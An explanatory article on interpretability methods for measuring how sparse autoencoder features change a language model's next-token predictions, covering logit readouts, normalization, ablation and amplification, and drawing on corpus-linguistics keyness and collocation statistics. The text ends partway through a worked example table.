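# Measuring what a language model feature does to next-token predictions: top-token lists, keyness and collocation statistics

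## Features, next-token predictions and the comparison of word frequencies

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Inside the network, the text is represented only as long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. Many of them break the activations up into features, which are directions in the space of activations, and treat each feature as one unit of meaning or function. For example, one feature may be associated with dashboards in computer code, and another with ice and freezers. Researchers often describe a feature by listing the ten or so pieces of text whose scores it raises most.

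Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have worked on a similar problem since at least the early 1980s. They compare two bodies of text to find the words that distinguish one from the other, and they disagree about which statistic to use to rank those words. The same statistics can describe a feature's effect on a model's predictions, given a substitute for the two bodies of text. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of these statistics with the usual top-token lists, so the case for using them rests on arithmetic and on experience with ordinary texts.

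### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The fixed list of possible tokens is the vocabulary, and the program that cuts text into tokens is the tokenizer. Most current tokenizers use some form of byte pair encoding. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) explains that this method began as a way to compress data. It finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often, merges them into one new symbol, and then does the same again. The byte-level version starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any string. After tens of thousands of merges, common words have their own tokens and rare words are split into several. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a well-known consequence: until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because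 they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

Vocabularies are large and have grown. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives the official vocabulary sizes as 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019, 32,000 for Llama 2, 202,048 for Llama 4 and 248,320 for Qwen3.5.

At each position in the text the model keeps a vector of activations, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer the vector holds the sum of everything the layers wrote. As Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, set it out, the model then normalizes this final vector $h_L$ (a rescaling step, written LN) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

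$$\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

The result $\ell$ holds one raw score per token, its logit. A token gets a high logit when the normalized vector points the same way as that token's row of the matrix. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a token $v$,

$$p_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the third logit changes the probabilities to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The first two tokens lose probability even though their logits stay the same, because the probabilities must sum to one. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. A list of logit changes is therefore different from a list of probability changes, even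 if both are described as "what the feature promotes".

### How a feature enters the sum

A model's activation vector has a few thousand dimensions, and researchers think it carries many more features than that, packed into overlapping directions. They call this superposition. The usual tool for unpacking it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. SAEs remain in wide use, according to Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, whose notation this follows with small changes. Given an activation vector $h$ from some layer, the SAE first encodes it:

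$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $a$ has one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the simplest SAEs $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then decodes:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{dec}} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ with as many entries as $h$. It is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is active at this position. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version of the SAE whose training loss is the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $a$. Minimizing the squared distance makes the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty keeps the number of active features small. In one set of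 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, each SAE has about 32,000 or 128,000 features, which is 8 or 32 times the width of the activations it decomposes.

Saying that a feature "adds its decoder direction to the activations" is shorthand. The model's own layers produce $h$, and the SAE's decomposition attributes the part $a_i d_i$ to feature $i$. Researchers can test what that part does by removing it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) set $a_i$ to zero and hold everything else in the SAE fixed, which amounts to subtracting $a_i d_i$ from the residual stream once, at that layer. The rest of the model then runs as usual, so any change in the logits comes from removing the feature's contribution.

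### Ten tokens out of a quarter of a million

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each of many SAE features. A typical page, for a feature from layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT in an SAE with 131,072 features, lists the ten tokens with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. The top ten are six forms of "dashboard" (with and without a capital, with and without a leading space, a plural, and the fragment "ashboard") and four forms of "dash", with scores from 2.17 down to 1.12. The bottom ten include "EconPapers", "wine", "Bitter" and "bite", with scores between −0.28 and −0.36. The top list is easy to understand, but the bottom one looks like noise, even if a reader could probably invent an explanation for it.

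Other lists are less tidy in other ways. In Liu and Deng's examples from Gemma-2-9B, one feature's top ten contains words for cold things, another has "your" in several languages, and a third has little in common beyond the letters "ex". For a feature in the larger Gemma-3-27B-IT, Neuronpedia lists ten top tokens that are mostly fragments in Arabic script, along with "is", "tais", a Chinese character and a piece of Telugu. That record comes from an automatic explainer, which uses another language model to describe the feature. The explainer's prompt also includes only the top ten logits.

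A list of ten tokens shows only about one in 25,000 of the tokens in Qwen3.5's vocabulary. The feature also affects nearly all the others, at least slightly, but the list doesn't show how. The reader's impression of what the feature does therefore depends on how the vocabulary is sorted. Sorting by logit change could give a quite different top ten from sorting by the rise in probability or by the ratio of new probability to old.

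In linguistics, different statistics can produce very different lists of distinctive words from the same texts. In *Not just frequency*, Gries (2025) ranked the words that distinguish the academic ("learned") texts in the Brown corpus, a million words of American English, from the rest. When words were scored only by how exclusive they are to the academic texts, thousands tied for first place, and a random sample of these includes "brucellosis", "gyro-stabilized" and "exogamy". Scoring words by how evenly they spread through the academic texts compared with the others put "results", "such", "may" and "these" at the top. The field's standard statistic, the log-likelihood score, gave a third list that mixes "of", "is" and "the" with "anode" and "staining", even though all 37 occurrences of "staining" are in one file. Gries makes a reasonable case for a combined score, but the differences between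 the lists matter more here than which score is best.

### Keyness and collocation

These rankings measure what linguists call keyness, which is how much more often a word occurs in one body of text, the target corpus, than in another, the reference corpus. High frequency alone is not enough. "The" is frequent in nearly any English text, so its frequency does not distinguish the target corpus. Mike Scott, whose software made the method popular, described the criterion as "unusual frequency, by comparison with a reference corpus" (quoted in *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis*, 2023). In the procedure that Rayson and Potts describe in *Analysing keyword lists*, the analyst counts every word in both corpora, computes a keyness value for each word from its two counts and the two corpus sizes, and sorts the words by that value. Words that are unusually frequent in the target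 corpus are positive keywords and words that are unusually rare there are negative keywords, much like the two lists on a feature's page.

Wulff and Gries (2024), in *CLLT 'versus' Corpora and IJCL*, compare how often the word "college" occurs in a Clinton corpus and a Trump corpus. It occurs 106 times in the 117,289 words of the Clinton corpus and 26 times in the 445,730 words of the Trump corpus. That is about 9 occurrences per 10,000 words against 0.6, or roughly fifteen times as often. If both corpora used the word at the same rate, the Clinton corpus would hold only 27 or 28 of the 132 occurrences. "College" is therefore key for Clinton by any sensible measure. Measures differ, however, in how they rank it against a word with a higher ratio but only three occurrences, or one with a lower ratio but three thousand.

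Which words come out as key depends heavily on the reference. Rayson and Potts describe a 2009 study in which Culpeper compared the speech of each of six characters in *Romeo and Juliet* with the speech of all the other characters. Romeo's positive keywords had to do with love. If the reference had been modern newspapers, the list would presumably have filled up with "thou" and "thy", which are key for the whole play and reveal little about Romeo in particular. Culpeper's reference matched the target in everything except the speaker, so the differences could be attributed to the speaker.

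Collocation is the tendency of two items to occur together more often than they would by chance. The linguist picks a word, called the node, and looks at the words near it. For example, "clear" follows "crystal" far more often than the overall frequency of "clear" would predict, so the two are collocates. "The" is also frequent near "crystal", but that doesn't make it a collocate, because it is frequent near everything. The calculation is almost the same as for keyness, and Wulff and Gries call keyword analysis essentially an extension of collocation research. Both start from a table of four counts, with the target corpus in keyword analysis taking the place of the node word in collocation research.

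### Predictions as target and reference

The comparison treats a corpus as a set of proportions, one for each word, that add up to one. A next-token prediction has the same form, with tokens in place of words, so the same arithmetic applies to a language model. The next-token probabilities with the feature acting can serve as the target, and the probabilities without it as the reference.

| | Keyness | Collocation | Effect of a feature |
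|---|---|---|---|
| Items to rank | words | neighbours of a node word | tokens in the vocabulary |
| Target | the corpus under study | text near the node | predictions with the feature acting |
| Reference | a comparison corpus | text elsewhere | predictions without the feature |
| Raw data | counts | counts | probabilities |

"Without the feature" has to mean the same contexts with the feature's contribution removed. A context is a stretch of text up to the point where the model predicts the next token. Comparing contexts where the feature is active with contexts where it is not would mix up the feature's effect with that of the surrounding text, although that comparison is easier and closer to ordinary collocation. A dashboard feature is presumably active in text about dashboards, where "widget" and "chart" are likely to come next whatever the feature does. Comparing predictions for the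 same context with and without the feature removes that problem, for the same reason that comparing Romeo's lines with Juliet's and Mercutio's removes "thou", which all three use.

The analogy with word frequencies fails in one respect, because a model's next-token probabilities can be computed exactly rather than estimated from a sample. Linguists count words in finite texts. Another month of Trump's speeches might have contained 15 uses of "college", or 40, and much of keyness statistics is designed to judge whether a difference in counts is more than chance. A single run of a model on a context gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and a second run gives the same numbers apart from small rounding differences. In Gries's data, thousands of words scored perfectly just because they never occurred in the reference corpus. Under a softmax, every token in theory has some probability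 both with and without the feature, since an exponential is always positive. One could have the model write text with and without the feature and then count the words, but for a single next token that would only add sampling error.

The set of contexts is still a sample. A feature may make "dashboard" much more likely after one sentence and hardly more likely after another, so a general statement about the feature depends on which contexts were used and how many. The number may be small. Neuronpedia's page for the dashboard feature draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, a little over three million positions, and lists the feature as active at 0.003% of positions. If that percentage refers to these prompts, the feature was active at about ninety positions, and several of them may well come from the same document.

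## Compute the top-token list from the weights and know what it measures

The usual top-token list, called the logit readout, needs no text, so it avoids the problem of choosing contexts. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, both fixed after training, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list shows the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

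The logit readout derives from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate layer's activations by the unembedding matrix, which gives what the model would predict if computation stopped there (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Direct logit attribution multiplies a single layer's output by the same matrix (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), and the logit readout multiplies a single feature's direction by it.

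### Multiply, centre and sort

Write $w_v$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $v$. Leaving normalization aside for now, the token's score is a dot product:

$$r_v = w_v \cdot d_i$$

This score is a rate per unit of activation. If the feature is active with strength $a_i$ and its contribution $a_i d_i$ reaches the end of the model unchanged, the logit of $v$ rises by $a_i r_v$. For example, with a score of 0.11 and an activation of 10, the logit rises by 1.1.

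Zero has no special meaning on this scale. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels in the softmax. If a feature's scores range from 0.1 to 0.5, some tokens must still lose probability even though every score is positive. Subtracting the mean score from every score (centring) removes the arbitrary constant without changing the order of the list.

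Even centred scores don't settle which tokens gain. The plain mean counts "the" and an obscure fragment of Thai equally, although one may have thousands of times the probability of the other. For a small increase in the feature's activation, the probability of $v$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_v}{da_i} = p_v \Big( r_v - \sum_u p_u r_u \Big)$$

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its score is above the average weighted by the current probabilities. If the tokens in the toy vocabulary, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the plain mean is 0.3 but the weighted mean is 0.42. Adding the scores to the logits lowers the second token's probability from 0.24 to 0.22, even though its score is positive and equal to the plain mean. Since the weighted mean depends on the context, the model's weights alone cannot determine which tokens a feature makes more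 likely.

### What normalization changes

The model normalizes its final vector before the unembedding, so anyone computing a readout has to decide how to handle that step. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by $s$, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Liu and Deng apply this step to the decoder direction on its own, while other researchers leave it out.

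Dividing by $s$ scales every score by the same factor and so preserves their order, but the learned weights can change it. Suppose a decoder direction is (3, 4), token A has the row (2, 0) and token B has the row (0, 1), which gives scores of 6 for A and 4 for B. If the learned weights are 1 and 2, the direction becomes (3, 8), the scores become 6 and 8, and B moves to the top. Some software multiplies these weights into the unembedding matrix in advance, so two "unnormalized" lists for the same feature may differ.

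Neither choice is quite what the model does, because the model divides by the size of the whole activation vector and the feature is only a small part of it. Let $s$ be that size with the feature and $s'$ the size without it, and let $r_v$ include the learned weights. If the feature's contribution reaches the end unchanged, its exact effect on the logit is

$$\ell_v - \ell'_v = \frac{a_i r_v}{s'} + \Big(1 - \frac{s}{s'}\Big)\,\ell_v$$

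The first term is the rescaled readout. The second term shrinks all logits by the same proportion when the feature makes the final vector longer, regardless of the feature's score for each token. If the vector grows by 2%, a token with a logit of 20 loses 0.4 and a token with a logit of 5 loses 0.1, so the distribution gets slightly flatter. A top-token list omits this effect, which hardly matters for a weak feature but could matter for a feature with a large activation and small scores.

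Liu and Deng defend their choice with a check on Gemma-2-9B. They compared normalized and unnormalized scores across 128 attention heads and found average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. These correlations compare rankings of features by attention score, so they don't show whether normalization reorders the tokens in a feature's list.

### A list with three good tokens

Neuronpedia has a page for a feature from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in an SAE with 131,072 features. An automatic explainer labelled the feature "skew". These are the two ends of its readout, with a leading space shown where the token has one:

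| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| " skew" | 0.11 | "conde" | −0.08 |
| " skewed" | 0.10 | "nergie" | −0.07 |
| " outliers" | 0.09 | a Thai fragment | −0.07 |
| " twisted" | 0.07 | "ане" | −0.07 |
| "qr" | 0.07 | " витами" | −0.06 |
| " outlier" | 0.07 | "mín" | −0.06 |
| " offset" | 0.07 | " hra" | −0.06 |
| "uers" | 0.07 | " diplom" | −0.06 |
| "shaw" | 0.07 | "ampie" | −0.06 |
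| " sku" | 0.07 | "aupt" | −0.06 |

Most readers would probably say that this feature promotes words about lopsided data, and would ignore "qr", "uers" and "shaw". There is some reason to ignore them, because every token from fourth place down scores 0.07, and "conde", at the other end, is further from zero.

A rough calculation shows how much of the list chance could produce. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. Among 128,000 random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth largest about 3.8. With a standard deviation of 0.017 that makes 0.075 and 0.064, which fits the lowest tokens in the table well. On the same scale " skew" is 6.5 standard deviations out and " outliers" is 5.3, and neither is plausible as luck. The other seven high tokens are within reach of chance. " twisted", " outlier" and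 " offset" likely do belong to the feature, but it is their meaning that suggests so, since their scores are the same as that of "qr". (The estimate is crude. Related tokens have related scores, and the page rounds to two decimals.)

Another feature from the same set of SAEs, at layer 7, has the label "normal distribution notation". Its top tokens on Neuronpedia include " Scientists", "approval", "fit", "Jeff", " Crossing" and "getFullYear". The highest score is 0.07 and the other nine are all 0.06, almost exactly what random draws with a standard deviation of 0.016 would give. Sorting the scores always produces a top ten, whether or not any token stands out, so "fit" and " Scientists" don't confirm the label, even if they seem related to it.

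Scores from different models or SAEs aren't directly comparable, because a score depends on the length of the decoder direction and the size of the unembedding rows as well as on the angle between them. The dashboard feature's top score of 2.17 therefore can't be compared directly with the score for " skew", which is a twentieth as large. It is better to look at how far a token's score stands out from the same feature's other scores.

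### The shape of all the scores

The full set of scores is available at no extra cost, and a histogram of it tells a reader things that ten tokens cannot. Three numbers summarize its shape. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the scores spread around their mean $\mu$. Skewness and kurtosis are averages over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \Big(\frac{r_v - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \Big(\frac{r_v - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4$$

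Skewness is positive when the long tail is on the promoted tokens' side and negative when it is on the suppressed tokens' side. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have scores very far from the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and "excess kurtosis" is the amount above that. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, and multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes only the standard deviation.

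In 2024, interpretability researchers used these statistics to sort the features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most features had histograms that looked like a bell curve with a few outliers, which were often related words. The researchers also described three other types. Prediction features have a heavy right tail and promote a whole class of tokens, such as numbers or verbs in a certain form. Suppression features have a long left tail. Partition features have two humps and split the vocabulary roughly in half, for example into tokens with and without a leading space.

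A top-ten list is bad at showing that a feature splits the vocabulary into large groups, such as tokens with and without a leading space. The list would contain ten tokens without a leading space, and the reader would look for some other theme among them. A top-ten list can also make the class of promoted tokens look too narrow. One GPT-2 feature's top ten suggested that it promoted two-letter capitals after a space, but comparing the scores of all fully capitalized tokens with the rest (a simple form of token set enrichment) showed that it raised capitalized tokens of many kinds.

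These statistics can miss a short, weak list of tokens that still makes sense. A token 6.5 standard deviations from the mean adds only $6.5^4 / 128{,}000$, or about 0.014, to the kurtosis. The three tokens that make the "skew" feature readable would together raise it from 3 to roughly 3.03. A single token would have to be almost 19 standard deviations out to add 1. It is therefore worth looking at the outliers themselves, even when kurtosis is low.

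### How many features have a coherent list

Liu and Deng tried to count the features whose lists make sense in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the logit readout and an input-side counterpart, which multiplies the model's embedding matrix $W_E$ by a feature's encoder direction (the weights that determine when the feature switches on). Each row of $W_E$ is the vector for one token as it enters the model, so the product scores how strongly each token would activate the feature. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output (tied embeddings), while Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate matrices.

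They wrote down 23 candidate measures of a good list. Some concern likeness among the top tokens, in spelling or in the model's own embeddings. Others concern how much of the total score the top few tokens hold, and a third group covers surface patterns such as shared prefixes, capitals and leading spaces. Many of the 23 turned out to measure nearly the same thing, so Liu and Deng kept three that correlate only moderately:

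- Levenshtein similarity is the average likeness in spelling between pairs of top-ten tokens. For each pair it is one minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. " skew" and " skewed" are two edits apart and the longer has seven characters, which gives 0.71.
- Cosine similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens.
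- Top-100 entropy measures how evenly the score is spread. It turns the 100 highest scores into proportions $p_v$ with a softmax and computes $-\sum p_v \log p_v$. The result is near zero if one token dominates and 4.61 if all 100 are equal.

The first two have to be high and the third low. All three work best for lists of variants of one word, so they suit a feature for " skew" and " skewed" better than one for something like the names of rivers.

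Entropy also depends on the scale of the scores, and therefore on whether the vector is normalized. The top ten scores Neuronpedia lists for the "skew" feature have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten tokens. Leaving the learned weights aside, normalizing a vector of length 1 with 4,096 entries multiplies it by 64. Multiplying the scores by 64 lowers the entropy to 1.74, even though the tokens and their order stay the same. Liu and Deng report that without normalization nearly all entropies cluster at the maximum. This dependence on scale undercuts their argument that only rank order matters.

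None of the measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the measure's median in a layer two thirds of the way through the model and used the same three cutoffs at every other layer. A feature counts as "semantic" if it passes all three. Averaged over layers, 24.01% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend mostly on the cutoffs, so it would be a mistake to quote "a quarter of features" as a fact about Gemma. In both models, half of the features pass with looser cutoffs, at the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass with stricter ones, at the 75th.

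The pattern across layers is much more stable, and its rank correlation with the original pattern stays above 0.95 over that range of cutoffs. In the Gemma models, many features pass in the first layers, fewer in the middle and more again near the end. In Llama, almost none pass at the start, and the share climbs to over 50% at the last layer. When Llama's features are scored on the input side, a very high share pass in the first layers and almost none after the first third.

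Tied embeddings probably explain the difference, and they make any top-token list from an early Gemma layer harder to interpret. A feature that detects the word the model has just read tends to have a decoder direction close to that word's embedding. Gemma uses the same vector as the word's row in the unembedding, so the word tops the "output" list even if the feature's role is to register the input. This may well partly explain the six forms of "dashboard" at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. In Llama, the embedding and unembedding matrices differ, and early features with clear input tokens have meaningless output lists.

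In one of two checks on their labels, Liu and Deng gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether the five had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the criteria at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, they sampled only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, which left out the borderline features, where disagreement would be most likely. They also gave the model the same lists that the criteria score, so the result is only about the coherence of the lists.

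The more important test is whether the feature affects its top token. For eight layers in each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng took 100 features that passed, ran the model on the text that most activates each one, and removed the feature. They paired each with a feature that failed all the criteria, had a decoder direction of nearly the same length and was active at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing the passing feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing its partner did. The median change per layer was 0.8 to 7.1 for the passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners.

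That is good evidence that a coherent list usually names a token the feature does affect, even at layer 5 of Gemma. But the comparison is tilted in the method's favor. Both changes were measured on the passing feature's own top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the partner to affect. The text was also the one that activates the passing feature most, while the partner only had to be active there. Matching the lengths of the decoder directions does not match the sizes of the contributions, because those also depend on the activations. And since Liu and Deng report absolute changes, we can't tell whether removal lowered the token's logit. They also report the change over the whole distribution as a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). The passing features had far larger effects by that measure too, but the difference in activation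 could explain some of that gap as well.

### What the list leaves out

The readout covers only a feature's direct effect. Suppose a feature adds $a_i d_i$ to the activations at layer $k$ of a model with $L$ layers. Later layers read the changed activations and produce different outputs of their own, so the final vector changes by

$$\Delta h_L = a_i d_i + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L} \Delta(\text{output of layer } j)$$

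The logit readout keeps the first term, which is the feature's direct effect on the logits, and drops the sum of its effects through later layers. For an SAE on the last layer, that sum doesn't exist. The "skew" feature is at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, so its readout leaves out any effects through the twenty layers that follow.

The missing terms can make a coherent list wrong. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that with the logit lens, a token that ranks highest at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and information that the model depends on may never show up as a top token. The missing terms can also make a list uninformative. For example, a feature might mark a name as the subject of a sentence so that a verb twenty words later can agree with it. This feature helps a later position find the name, so its decoder direction need not point towards any token.

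Liu and Deng found many features that seem suited to directing attention in the next layer. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, matches a query from one position with keys from others. They used the weights to compute which features would attend to which in the next layer. Features that would put over 95% of their attention on ten others made up 54% of the dictionary in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are rough because the calculation has each feature compete against the entire dictionary, although only a few features are active at once. Still, in at least 93% of pairs, removing one of these features changed the next layer's attention more than removing a matched feature did. In the Gemma models, features with coherent token lists also tended to have weaker attention scores than other features in most layers, although the two groups overlapped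 a lot.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), they computed token scores for SAE features and measured the kurtosis of each feature's scores. A feature for numeric limits had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were "limit" in several forms and languages. Most features had low kurtosis. One for the loop variable in a countdown loop had 0.3, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation had 0.5, and the top tokens of both were unrelated to what the feature seemed to represent. After excluding features that simply trigger a specific next word, the researchers found that the share of features above their kurtosis threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

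Those scores already include an estimate of the later layers' work. The readout in effect treats all later layers as if they passed the activations on unchanged. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, puts an average of what the layers do in place of that assumption. A Jacobian is a matrix that holds the response of every output to a small change in every input. They computed it from layer $k$ to the final layer over a thousand prompts and averaged the results into one matrix $J_k$. The scores for a feature become

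$$r^{J}_v = w_v \cdot (J_k\, d_i)$$

and setting $J_k$ to the identity matrix gives back the plain readout. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the method in just this way, ranking the vocabulary for a single direction and reporting both ends.

The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but differ more in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens recovers sensible words that the logit lens misses. In roughly the first third of the model, neither gives readable output. The Jacobian lens uses an average Jacobian, but the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. If a feature promotes a word in one kind of sentence and suppresses it in another, the average could therefore show no effect on that word.

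The plain readout is more useful than you would expect from its assumptions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the standard logit lens strongly predicts whether adding a vector to a model's activations will change its output as intended, despite the mismatch in normalization. Gurnee and colleagues also call it quite useful in practice. For features in the last few layers, there is little reason to prefer a more elaborate method.

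The Jacobian lens has drawbacks as a measure of next-token predictions. Its average includes effects on all later positions, so a high score may mean that the feature makes a word more likely at some point in the following text. Gurnee and colleagues found that through most of the network it matches the model's actual next-token probabilities less well than the plain logit lens does. They consider this an advantage because they want to see what the model is computing before it reaches an answer. They also tried a version limited to the current position, which should be closer to what a top-token list is supposed to show, but it is still an average over prompts. Measuring a feature's total effect on the next token in a given context requires running the model twice, once with the feature and once without.

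## Measure the change in predictions by switching the feature off or up

Researchers have set up the two runs in several ways, and the choice can change which tokens rank highest. Here $p_v$ is the target probability of token $v$, from the run with the feature acting, and $q_v$ is its reference probability, from the other run.

### Remove the feature or force it

Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero in text that normally activates it, which measures what the feature contributes in normal use. The ordinary run is the target, and the run without the feature is the reference. Amplification raises the activation instead and works on any text. It measures what the feature can do when its activation is forced up. The amplified run is then the target, and the ordinary run is the reference.

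*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used ablation on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 and found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name by an average of 0.67 logits in sentences where the feature's name was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. The usual lead is about 3.7 logits, so the feature contributes to the answer, but the model can still get the answer without it.

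Removing fifteen such features at once left 98% of the answers correct. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the name. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each feature matters mostly for one name, so removing fifteen takes away only about one relevant feature per sentence.

Ablating a single feature can still understate its effect if other features serve the same function. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed nine features together in Gemma-2-2B, and accuracy on a word-labelling task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other, similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the first nine one at a time might have produced only small changes.

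Amplification suits features that are rarely active, since it needs no text that activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a version that runs the model once on a neutral prompt with the feature amplified, then checks whether the top tokens of the feature's logit readout become likely. Features that did well on this check were also better for steering (amplifying a feature to change what the model writes).

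You can amplify a feature by adding a fixed amount $\alpha d_i$ to the activations or by clamping the feature, which sets its activation to a fixed value. Clamping at 5 raises an activation of 0 by 5 but lowers an activation of 12 by 7, so an average over mixed contexts would combine amplification with suppression. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds a fixed amount for this reason.

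In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) amplify features in text that already activates them. They cut each text off at the first token where the feature is active and add to the feature's activation from there on. This seems a sensible compromise, because the feature acts more strongly than usual but where the model would have used it.

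### Compare one reconstruction with another

An SAE does not reproduce the model's activations perfectly. Let $e = h - \hat{h}$ be the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to capture. Removing feature $i$ from the reconstruction gives

$$\hat{h}_{-i} = \hat{h} - a_i d_i$$

It may seem natural to compare this with the original activation $h$, since that is what the model normally uses. But the two differ by more than the feature:

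$$h - \hat{h}_{-i} = a_i d_i + e \qquad\qquad \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{-i} = a_i d_i$$

The error can easily be larger than the feature's contribution. Suppose fifty features are active, their contributions are equally long and at right angles to each other, and together they account for 90% of the squared length of the activation vector. Each contribution is then about 13% as long as the vector, and the error is about 32% as long. The error at a given position is the same whichever feature you remove, so the same tokens could appear in the lists of unrelated features.

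Hoang and colleagues therefore use the full reconstruction as their baseline. Write $F(u)$ for the logits that the rest of the model produces when the vector $u$ replaces the activations at that layer and position. The feature's effect on the logits is

$$\Delta\ell = F(\hat{h}) - F(\hat{h}_{-i})$$

(Hoang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. A positive number in their results means that a token's logit rises when the feature is removed.)

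Another valid option is to keep the error in both runs and compare $F(h)$ with $F(h - a_i d_i)$. Liu and Deng do this by subtracting a feature's contribution from the residual stream, and Paulo and colleagues do it by setting a feature to zero. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the same correction when amplifying features in models that write text by gradually removing noise. Both comparisons isolate $a_i d_i$, but they can give different answers because the later layers are not linear and start from different vectors. Keeping the error seems better for describing the model itself, because $F(h)$ then gives the model's actual predictions.

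Comparisons between amplification methods need the same care. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures each method's gains relative to that method's own output at zero strength, so that how well the method reconstructs the activations doesn't affect its measured gains.

### Average logits or average probabilities

Each context gives a change for every token, and a general description needs an average over contexts. Averaging logit changes and averaging log-probability changes give the same ranking. In a single context,

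$$\log \frac{p_v}{q_v} = \Delta\ell_v - \log\frac{Z_p}{Z_q}$$

where $Z_p$ and $Z_q$ are the sums of exponentials that the softmax divides by in the two runs. The last term is the same for every token, so its average is too. Log-probabilities are easier to read, because zero means no change. (Gemma 2 squashes large logits before the softmax, and the equation holds only for the squashed ones.)

Averaging the probabilities themselves can give a different ranking. In this made-up example, each cell shows the probability without the feature and then with it:

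| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average probability | Average log ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " chart" | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.0001 → 0.0001 | 0.100 → 0.200 | 0.5 |
| " gauge" | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.001 → 0.008 | 0.0255 → 0.029 | 1.5 |

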